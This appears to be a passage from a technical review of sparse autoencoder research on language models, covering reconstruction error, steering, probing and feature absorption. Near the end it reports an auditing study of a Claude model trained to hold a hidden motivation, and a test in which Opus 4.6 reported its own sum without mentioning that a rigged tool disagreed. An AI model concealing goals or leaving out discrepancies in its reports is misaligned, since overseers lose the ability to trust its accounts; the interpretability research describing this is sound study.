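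If the recovery score is a form of loss recovered, residual-stream SAEs could score well simply because deleting the residual stream raises the loss so much. They could then have both the highest delta loss and one of the highest recovery scores, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

The low scores for attention are also hard to compare, because the Gemma SAEs take attention outputs before the final linear map and the Qwen3 SAEs take them after it. He and colleagues suggest that attention outputs depend more on relations between tokens, which would make errors in reconstructing them more harmful. But in the smaller model, the attention SAEs with 65,536 latents recovered performance less reliably than those with 16,384, and in layer 2 they explained unusually little of the variance. A wider dictionary should be able to do at least as well as a narrower one, so some of the weakness probably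 comes from training rather than from the attention outputs themselves.

Both studies define variance explained the same way, but their results differ. In the 4-billion-parameter model, SAEs on the MLP outputs of the middle layers explained notably less variance than those on the residual stream or attention outputs. He and colleagues think these layers may contain more entangled features, but they did not test this. Normalisation may also contribute. Gemma rescales each MLP output before adding it to the residual stream and Qwen3 does not, so a few tokens with very large outputs could dominate the variance in Qwen3.

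The attention SAEs in this model explained more variance, but the MLP SAEs still recovered performance better. The evidence so far supports the general conclusion that errors in the residual stream increase the loss most, in nats. It doesn't show that any site is easier to reconstruct in every model.

### What the leftover error contains

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 has an error floor that no increase in SAE width removes. This suggests that the error is not only due to the simplest explanation, a dictionary that is too small and lacks latents for rarer features. If it were, a wider SAE should keep reducing the error.

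Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector $e=x-\hat{x}$ directly. They fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts $e$ from the original activation vector $x$, and split the error into two parts:

$$e = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(e-Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}.$$

A missing feature would show up in the linear part. Suppose the dictionary has no latent for a feature with unit direction $u$ and strength $s$. The error then contains $su$. The dot product $u\cdot x$ gives $s$ plus a little interference, so the matrix $uu^{\top}$ turns $x$ into approximately $su$. One matrix can do this for many missing features if their directions don't overlap much.

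Engels and colleagues tested 329 SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope on about 247,000 activation vectors, fitting the linear maps on 150,000 and evaluating them on the rest. The linear part typically accounted for about half of the variance in the error, though the share ranged from 15% to 72%. The squared length of the error was more predictable, with a linear formula explaining 70–95% of its variation between tokens. Wider and narrower SAEs reconstructed largely the same tokens poorly.

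Shrinkage doesn't explain the linear part. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% too short, but if the matrix had only corrected their length, its prediction would have pointed in the same direction as $x$. The cosine similarity between the prediction and $x$ was only about 0.5.

As the SAEs became wider at a fixed L0, the linear error shrank, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in middle layers and fell somewhat in some others. If a middle-layer SAE has an FVU of 0.3 and half of its error is nonlinear, that half accounts for about 0.15 of the variance. On this evidence, a much wider SAE with the same L0 would still leave about 0.15 unexplained.

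Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B SAE. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These differences are small but in the expected direction, and they suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer of the features the original SAE missed, though it may still contain some.

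When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, the prediction loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size. The nonlinear error therefore contains something the model uses, rather than just noise.

Improving the encoder by using a search algorithm to choose the latents, with the same dictionary and L0, lowered the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Reconstructions from SAEs on the components feeding into the layer predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error, depending on the component. These predictions could help researchers trace circuits, but they leave most of the error unexplained.

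### Are the errors unusually harmful?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether the direction of an SAE's error matters as well as its length. Gurnee replaced activation vectors in GPT-2 Small's residual stream with their reconstructions, and then with random vectors at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, about two to four and a half times as much as the random vectors did. This looked like a serious problem, because it meant that squared error understated the damage and that SAEs made systematic errors in directions that strongly affected the model's predictions.

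*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) confirmed the difference but questioned the comparison. Real activation vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, while a random vector spreads its length evenly over all of them and therefore puts much of it in directions the model rarely uses.

For a more realistic comparison, they took the difference between two activation vectors from unrelated text and scaled it to the length of the SAE's error. Under the linear representation hypothesis, this difference is a combination of real feature directions, because any constant part cancels out. They also tried artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Both changes affected predictions about as much as the SAE's errors did, although the match varied between layers.

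An SAE error therefore does about as much harm as a change of the same length made by mixing in content from unrelated text. This isn't unusually harmful for a change that resembles real activity, but it means that the part the SAE misses includes directions the model uses. FVU alone can't show this, which is a good reason to report delta loss as well.

### Training on the model's predictions

To preserve what the transformer does, one can include its predictions in the training loss. Dan Braun and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as end-to-end training. They splice the SAE into the model, compare the resulting predictions with the original ones, and backpropagate through the later layers to the SAE. In the purest form, which *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses as a comparison, the loss is only the KL divergence between the spliced and original predictions, and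 TopK keeps the latents sparse.

Different activation vectors can lead to the same predictions, so an SAE trained on the KL divergence alone may produce the right output through different computations in later layers. Braun and colleagues therefore preferred a version that also penalises reconstruction errors in those layers.

Karvonen (2025) estimates in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* that end-to-end training takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training, because each step runs the language model twice and then passes gradients back through it. End-to-end training also prevents researchers from shuffling activation vectors or reusing stored ones for several SAEs.

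Karvonen's cheaper alternative is to train on squared error as usual and add the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. McDougall and colleagues use a slightly more general version of this objective in *Gemma Scope 2*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{finetune}}=\frac{\mathrm{MSE}+\alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL}+10^{-8}}.$$

MSE is the SAE's squared reconstruction error. The factor $\alpha$ scales the KL divergence to match the MSE, because Karvonen found that the two can differ by a factor of 50 to 1,000. If the MSE is 0.2 and the KL divergence is 0.001, $\alpha$ is 200 and both terms equal 0.2. The researcher then sets their relative weight with $\beta$, where 0 gives ordinary training and 1 gives Karvonen's equal weighting. The optimiser has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant, because otherwise $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}$ would equal the MSE and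 the KL divergence would have practically no effect on the gradient.

McDougall and colleagues finetuned only a few of their SAEs this way and report no measured gain, so the evidence comes from Karvonen's experiments, in which the short finetuning phase reduced delta loss by 20–50%. In a comparison using SAEs with 65,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B for 500 million tokens, finetuning matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active latents and took about half the time. It did worse at 20 active latents, where training had not converged.

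Changing the SAE's weight matrices by a matrix of rank 2, close to the lowest rank possible, achieved more than half of the improvement. Ordinary SAEs apparently share an error that hurts predictions and is easy to fix. Adapting the language model to the SAE also helped, but combining such methods with finetuning added little.

The evidence that the latents improve is weaker. On SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, finetuned ReLU SAEs were better inputs for simple classifiers but worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier. Finetuning had smaller and less consistent effects on TopK SAEs. SAEs trained entirely end to end did worse than ordinary ones on several tests, despite a similar delta loss. Karvonen suspects that unshuffled training data may be one reason, but also says these latents may be closer to what the model computes and harder to detect with the tests.

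Lee and Heimersheim's results give that second possibility little support. They pushed GPT-2 Small's activation vectors along the decoder directions of latents that were inactive in the passage. If end-to-end training found the directions most important to the model's computation, pushing along its latents should have changed the model's predictions more than pushing along ordinary latents. At an L0 of about 30, latents trained only on KL divergence had the smallest effect of the three kinds tested. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at the same L0.

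End-to-end training also makes delta loss less useful as a check. Low delta loss is good evidence that an ordinary SAE's reconstruction keeps the information the model uses, because the SAE wasn't trained to achieve it. In a finetuned SAE, low delta loss is partly a result of the training objective. Finetuning is a reasonable choice for tracing circuits, where Karvonen notes that the reconstruction error is often among the most important contributors to a result, but it makes tests other than reconstruction more necessary for judging the quality of the latents.

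## Testing what a latent responds to and what it changes

Training gives each latent an encoder row and a decoder direction, but even a low reconstruction error doesn't show what the latent represents. Researchers usually label a latent by collecting the passages on which it fires most strongly and looking for what they have in common. They can then test how well the label predicts where the latent fires, and whether changing the latent's activation changes the model's output in a way that fits the label.

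### The Arabic-script latent

Bricken and colleagues ran both kinds of test on a latent from their SAE with 4,096 latents, trained on the MLP hidden activations of a one-layer transformer. The latent fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which all use the Arabic script. This label is unusually easy to test because a program can recognise the script from its character codes. For a piece of text $s$, the program computes

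$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{Arabic script})}{P(s)},$$

which is positive when $s$ is more likely in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, about 620 times the base rate. The share is 98% when the activation is above 5 but only 25% when the latent is barely active. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, but most of the weakest activations are still on other text. These weak activations matter less because a latent's effect on the next-token scores in a one-layer model is roughly proportional to its activation.

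The latent also misses some Arabic text. In a random sample, it failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but another latent for Arabic script fired on exactly those tokens. Some Arabic characters take up two tokens, and the latent typically fires only on the second, while a different latent fires on the first. "Arabic script" is a good description of the text the latent fires on, but it doesn't predict the latent's response to every token. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's activation and the program's score, with negative scores set to zero, was 0.74.

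A low correlation can come from a flaw in the program the latent is compared with. Bricken and colleagues also studied a latent for DNA sequences, comparing it with a program that accepts only strings of the letters A, T, C and G. In nearly all the sampled cases where the two disagreed, the text was DNA that the program had missed, for example because it contained a space. They chose these latents because a simple program can recognise what they respond to. For most latents, such as one for text about fantasy games, nobody can write such a program.

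### Changing the activation

These tests concern only the text that makes the latent fire. To find out whether the transformer uses the latent's direction, researchers change the latent's activation and run the rest of the model. If latent $i$ has activation $f_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, they replace the activation vector $x$ with

$$x' = x + (\alpha-f_i)\,d_i.$$

A latent can be set to $\alpha$ by adding $(\alpha - f_i)d_i$ to the activation vector, where $f_i$ is the latent's current activation and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. This leaves everything else in the vector unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The change is an ablation when $\alpha=0$, and is usually called clamping or steering when $\alpha$ is large. If the latent fires at 6, ablating it subtracts $6d_i$ from the vector, and clamping it to 10 adds $4d_i$.

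In a short Arabic passage, ablating the latent lowered the probability of every token in Arabic script and raised the probability of the full stop, which other scripts also use. The effect was larger where the latent had been more active. Bricken and colleagues then clamped the latent to the highest activation they had observed and gave the model the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10". The model would normally continue with more numbers, but it produced text in Arabic script.

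These results are separate evidence because the SAE never has access to the weights that turn the MLP's hidden activations into predictions, so nothing in its training favours directions that make Arabic tokens more likely. If the latent reflected a pattern that the transformer did not use, ablating it should have had little effect or changed unrelated tokens. Multiplying the decoder direction by the later weights had already suggested that the latent favours Arabic tokens, but that calculation could overstate its influence. Ablation on real text rules out, for example, the possibility that the latent fires only where the rest of the model makes those tokens extremely unlikely.

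### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

A one-layer transformer has only simple features. Templeton and colleagues used their SAE with 34 million latents to find a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet. Checking character codes can't identify mentions of a bridge, so they had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 of the latent's activations from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label clearly describes the text that activates the latent).

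Nearly all of the latent's strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It activated more weakly on other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. It also activated on pictures of the bridge. When Templeton and colleagues ran the model on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, the latent had the highest average activation of any latent in every example.

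Clamping the latent to ten times its highest observed activation made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. No real text produces such a high activation, so this result reveals little about what the latent does at ordinary strengths. The effect is also crude, since any direction that makes the model more likely to mention the bridge might produce it.

One latent for computer code fires on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fires on division by zero and on invalid inputs, so Templeton and colleagues labelled it as a latent for errors in code rather than for typos. When they clamped it to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they clamped it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without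 the mistake.

The other latent fires on functions that add numbers, including functions that do so by calling another function. Templeton and colleagues clamped it while the model computed the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum. The wrong answer is good evidence that the latent affects the calculation itself, not only whether the model talks about addition.

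### Automated interpretability

Nobody can examine millions of latents by hand. Bricken and colleagues therefore adapted a method that OpenAI had developed for neurons, in which a language model both writes the labels and tests them:

1. Collect passages on which the latent fires, from weak to strong, and record its activation on each token.
2. Give some of these passages to a language model and ask it to explain what the latent responds to.
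3. Give the model only the explanation and some new passages, and ask it to predict the latent's activation on each token.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

Bricken and colleagues used 60 new passages of nine tokens for each latent, which gave 540 predictions. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual activations, which is 1 if the predictions put the tokens in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than guesses. Half of the passages came from across the latent's activation range, because a rare latent would hardly ever fire on random text alone, and a unit that responds to several unrelated things could appear to respond to just one if only its strongest examples were used.

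Using explanations of latents and neurons, Claude predicted the activations of latents significantly better than those of neurons. In a separate test, it used the same explanations to judge whether a latent or neuron would make a given token more likely. Half of the tokens were ones that the latent or neuron made much more likely, and half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

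Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement more than any automatic score. One of them rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which, and considered 11 levels of activation separately. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the rater couldn't suggest what the neuron might represent.

Templeton and colleagues repeated the automated comparison on 100 random latents and 100 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet, and the latents again scored significantly higher. They also checked whether the latents merely duplicated neurons from earlier layers. For 82% of the latents they sampled, no earlier neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. The advantage over neurons may be smaller in newer models, since Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in a 2026 model were fairly easy to describe.

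### Weak activations and missed cases

A label usually describes a latent's strong activations better than its weak ones. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a weak activation might mean that the model is less certain the concept is present, or that the text is about something related. It might also come from interference, or from a slight error in the decoder direction or the label. Setting weak activations to zero made latents more specific and hardly increased the reconstruction error, so at least some of them seem to carry little information.

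Missed cases are harder to measure than false alarms. A researcher can find false alarms by checking only the text on which the latent fires, but finding missed cases requires a representative sample of all the text that fits the label. Such a sample is difficult to collect for an abstract concept, and Templeton and colleagues left this problem to later work.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The latent could tell whether an English text contained the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when they translated the texts into French. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The latent fired more strongly on the English phrase than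 on its translation into any of 15 other languages, and it did not fire on the French translation. Tests on English text alone would not have shown that this latent, unlike the Golden Gate Bridge latent, responds to a concept mainly as expressed in one language.

Some automatic labels are wrong. One latent picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

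### Labels that don't predict effects

A correct description of when a latent fires may not predict the effect of changing it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input latents, which mainly detect something in the text, from output latents, which mainly make particular tokens more likely. They applied the model's final layer directly to a latent's decoder direction and took the 20 tokens it favours most. A latent has a high input score if the tokens on which it fires most strongly are among these 20.

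For the output score, they strongly increased the latent's activation after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They then took the most likely of the 20 tokens and calculated the rise in

$$\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

where $p$ is the token's probability, $r$ is its rank among all possible next tokens and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The factor in brackets is close to 1 for any highly ranked token, so the score is roughly the rise in probability.

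A latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", rather than write "primary" itself. Another latent, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced fluent sentences about hair.

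Few latents scored high on both measures. In both Gemma 2 models that Arad and colleagues studied, latents in the first half of the layers usually had high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third. Latents in between tended to score low on both, which may mean that they represent intermediate steps.

In May 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar problem with latents from a cross-layer transcoder. When the model was asked for the colour of grass, two latents for "green" fired on the same token. They responded most strongly to similar passages and favoured similar output tokens. Suppressing the first changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the second had no effect. The second latent was connected to later latents for hexadecimal colour codes. When the model was asked for the hex code for green, suppressing this latent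 changed the answer to the code for blue.

The team then collected ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, only one latent affected the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents by how likely they were to be that one. Its score was 0.457 when it had only the top passages, on a scale where 0 means that the right latent always came first and random rankings average 0.5. Adding the favoured output tokens and the connections to later latents improved the score to 0.355. The experiment is small and preliminary, but the score with only the top passages is barely better than guessing, which is a serious problem for labels that rely on those passages alone.

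### Steering compared with labelled examples

If researchers already know which concept they want, they don't need an SAE to find a direction for it. They can collect examples with and without the concept and subtract the average activation vectors:

$$w = \bar{x}_{\text{with}}-\bar{x}_{\text{without}}.$$

Adding a multiple of this difference-in-means vector to the residual stream steers the model in the same way as adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction.

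Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared such methods in *AxBench*, using two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took 500 concepts per layer from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents and had GPT-4o mini write examples for each concept. The methods that use labelled examples had 72 positive and 72 negative ones per concept. To score steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which gives more weight to low ratings and is 0 if any rating is 0.

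| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Much of the SAE's poor result on detection comes from the labels. Wu and colleagues wrote the test texts to match each latent's label, yet the latent often failed to distinguish them from other texts. When they used the labelled examples to choose the best latent instead, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the dictionary usually had a suitable latent, but choosing by label missed it. However, a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914 on this task, so even the best latent was hardly better.

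Choosing a latent that detected the concept better did not improve steering. The linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries, was likewise among the best at detection and among the worst at steering. One reason may be interference, which can make the best direction for detecting a concept differ from the concept's own direction, as with an SAE's encoder rows and decoder directions.

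### Choosing better latents for steering

Arad and colleagues argued that many of the latents Wu and colleagues used were unsuitable for steering. They repeated the steering test on Gemma 2 9B using only latents with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, measured by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, measured by Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
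| SAE, measured by Arad and colleagues, high output score | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it comes from other differences in the set-up, because their score without selection was already well above Wu and colleagues'. Compared with their own score without selection, selection improved the result by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. Removing latents also removes their concepts, so the selected SAE scores are averages over the remaining concepts, while the scores for LoRA and prompting come from the full set. The results therefore show that the output score identifies latents that steer well, but not that an SAE can steer towards any given concept almost as well as LoRA can.

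Better labels may help even more. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They labelled a latent "baseball" if it fired on a large share of the tokens in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely did so in other posts. They used only tags with at least 50 posts and kept the 50 best matches per forum.

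On several forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting. The LoRA score comes from the older, harder concepts, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because "baseball" is a simpler request than many automatic labels. The clearest evidence is that the latents nearly caught up with prompting on the score for including the concept.

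Jørgensen and Hansen also used the output score to select latents, but leaving it out made little difference. This surprised them, because a latent that detects a topic doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. Perhaps a latent that fires throughout posts on one topic is more likely to represent the topic than one that fires on a single word. Picking the latents with the highest statistical scores is probably not the best selection method. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that this method is suboptimal across several tasks, and that latents similar to a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well.

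Prompting remains better than steering with latents for practical control of a model, based on these results. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe such steering as "controlled damage" and see its value mainly in research, where it can confirm that a latent's label is right.

### Latents as inputs to classifiers

Classification is in principle a more favourable test for SAEs. A linear probe has thousands of weights to fit, so with few or noisy examples it may learn accidental patterns. If each latent stands for one concept, a classifier that uses only a few latents should be less likely to learn them.

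Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs improve classification on 113 tasks, mostly with layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they chose up to 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They also applied five standard methods directly to the activation vectors. To measure what SAEs add, they selected the method that did best on validation data, with and without SAEs among the options, and compared the two selections on new test data.

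With plenty of data, the researcher would choose the SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average result would be slightly worse than if it weren't an option. SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes or with wrong labels. On eight tasks where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, SAE classifiers often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. The living-room latent shows how this can happen, since a classifier that relies on it has learned to detect an English phrase.

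Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAEs when using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation on the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method raised the share of tasks on which SAEs outperformed ordinary probes from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the share fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine information from all the tokens, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

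Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in prompts and tested them on prompts unlike the training data. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also took little compute. According to notes on this work, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, the test prompts used new jailbreaks (ways to get around a model's safeguards), and the linear probes were nearly perfect. The notes also report that latents that seem interpretable can miss many cases.

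Because of these and parallel results, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment", but it didn't abandon SAEs. Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy, who helped write the announcement, later released Gemma Scope 2. Anthropic was still publishing new SAE methods in June 2026.

The probing results are strong evidence against using current SAEs in place of ordinary classifiers, but weaker evidence about whether the latents are the right ones. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of the model's true features might help only slightly, because linear probes already work so well. In a post about the paper, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they add that a future kind of SAE might still be useful.

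### Finding what nobody labelled

A probe or a difference-in-means vector requires someone to name the concept first. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs don't have this limitation. Many researchers now see discovering concepts as the main use of SAEs, but comparisons on known concepts don't test how well they do this.

Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to find problems in two datasets. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, but its activations often didn't match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the dataset's label for about 25% of them. On the mislabelled sentences, this latent was more accurate than a larger SAE classifier or logistic regression. Another latent could distinguish ChatGPT's text from human writing, but it fired mainly on punctuation. In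 that dataset, the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space.

Kantamneni and colleagues later found that logistic regression could have revealed both problems. The SAE was more convenient because others had already labelled its latents. It can also split a difference between two sets of text into several parts, while a probe gives only one direction. These are advantages, but two examples found by researchers looking closely at the data don't show that SAEs find things other methods would miss.

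### Natural language autoencoders

A newer method also aims at discovery but dispenses with the dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe an autoencoder developed at Anthropic that has ordinary text in the middle instead of latents. It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer takes one activation vector from the residual stream and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor has only this text and tries to recover the vector. If the text is $z$, training minimises

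$$\|x-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2,\qquad z\sim \mathrm{AV}(x),$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a smaller error.

This objective doesn't require the explanations to make sense to a person, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of the text leading up to each token, then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting point. The finished autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variance. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% with fewer than 300 active latents per token, though in a different model and layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French. This made the reconstruction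 only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

A natural language autoencoder writes a new description for each vector instead of using a fixed dictionary like an SAE, so it can express combinations that no single latent represents. But the descriptions contain many false statements. For example, one mentioned a specific historical source when the text was only about Korean historical records in general. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that did not. Statements about the text are easier to check than statements about the model's reasoning.

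Like latents, the explanations can be tested by intervention. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", and the explanation at the end of the previous line mentioned this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, reconstructed vectors from both versions, and added a multiple of the difference between them to the residual stream. The steering worked about half the time, and the most common endings were then "mouse" and "house".

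Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a direct test of whether an AI auditor could discover a model's hidden motivation. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a motivation that produced dozens of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without access to the training data that caused the motivation, the auditor found it 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools, including SAEs. This is a poor result for SAEs, which should have an advantage over probes on this kind of task, but the test covered only one artificial case and the new method usually failed too.

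The method generates hundreds of tokens for every activation vector, which takes too much compute to be practical for monitoring long texts. An SAE needs only one pass through its encoder. SAE latents can also help check the method's text explanations. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the tool was rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The text explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this by tracing the influence of SAE latents on the reply. Latents for "ends with 91" had fired on the original problem, and they influenced the reply more than the tool's result did.

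## How the latents change with dictionary size and random seed

Tests of labels and effects apply only to the latents of one SAE. Another SAE trained on the same activation vectors will learn a partly different set, depending on its width, its L0 and even its random starting weights. Some of these differences are only in detail, but others leave a latent inactive on some inputs that fit its label.

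### One latent becomes three

Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths trained on the same one-layer transformer. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, while the SAE with 4,096 had three: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 text that encodes ordinary ASCII characters. They call this feature splitting, and take it to mean that a larger dictionary represents the same structure in finer detail.

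The decoder directions of the three latents are very similar, which explains why a small dictionary can use one latent in their place. Suppose three unit vectors have pairwise cosine similarities of 0.8. A single latent pointing along their average captures 87% of the squared length of each, so splitting it into three recovers only the remaining 13%. A small SAE reduces its reconstruction error more by using the two extra latents for other features, but a large one has enough latents to include the split as well.

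Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a similar split in a Gemma Scope SAE, with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with an uppercase "L". Splits like this are mostly harmless, because both latents are easy to find and together cover what a single latent would.

Larger dictionaries also contain latents with no counterpart in smaller ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. An added latent that improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction contains information that was missing, while one that worsens it duplicates something the SAE already represented. In SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, added latents tended to improve reconstruction if their cosine similarity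 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

By this criterion, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were new compared with an SAE half as wide. One of the new latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's average squared error is 3.29 on tokens where this latent fires and 2.70 elsewhere, while the larger SAE's is 2.52 and 2.23. A small dictionary therefore misses some things altogether, rather than just representing everything more coarsely than a large one.

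### The arithmetic of absorption

Splitting can also leave a general latent in place but with exceptions. Suppose a transformer represents "starts with S" along a direction $u$ and the word "short" along a direction $v$, where both directions have length one and are at right angles. The word "short" always starts with S, so $v$ never occurs without $u$. Leaving out everything else, the activation vector is $u$ for "sun" and $u+v$ for "short". An SAE with two latents can represent both words exactly in two ways:

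| Word | Input | Separate latents: "starts with S", "short" | Absorbing latents: "starts with S", "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | $u$ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "short" | $u+v$ | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

With separate latents, the decoder directions are $u$ and $v$. Both latents fire on "short", so L0 is 2 and the L1 penalty is proportional to $1+1=2$. In the absorbing solution, the latent for "short" has the decoder direction $(u+v)/\sqrt2$, so it reconstructs the whole input alone. L0 is then 1, and the L1 penalty is proportional to the length of $u+v$, $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Both solutions reconstruct the input perfectly, so the absorbing solution has the lower total loss because its sparsity penalty is smaller.

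An ordinary encoder can implement this. With the encoder row $u-v$, the general latent has activation 1 on $u$ and 0 on $u+v$. With the row $\sqrt2\,v$, the specific latent has activation 0 on $u$ and $\sqrt2$ on $u+v$. The general latent now fires on words that start with S, except "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific latent replaces the general one on "short".

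The loss also falls steadily on the way from one solution to the other. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, with the general latent's encoder row equal to $u-\delta v$ and the specific latent's decoder direction proportional to $v+\delta u$. On "short", the two activations add up to

$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which is 2 when $\delta=0$, 1.62 when $\delta=0.5$ and 1.41 when $\delta=1$. Chanin and colleagues prove the same result for an SAE whose decoder directions can have any length at no cost. In that case the sum falls from 2 to 1.

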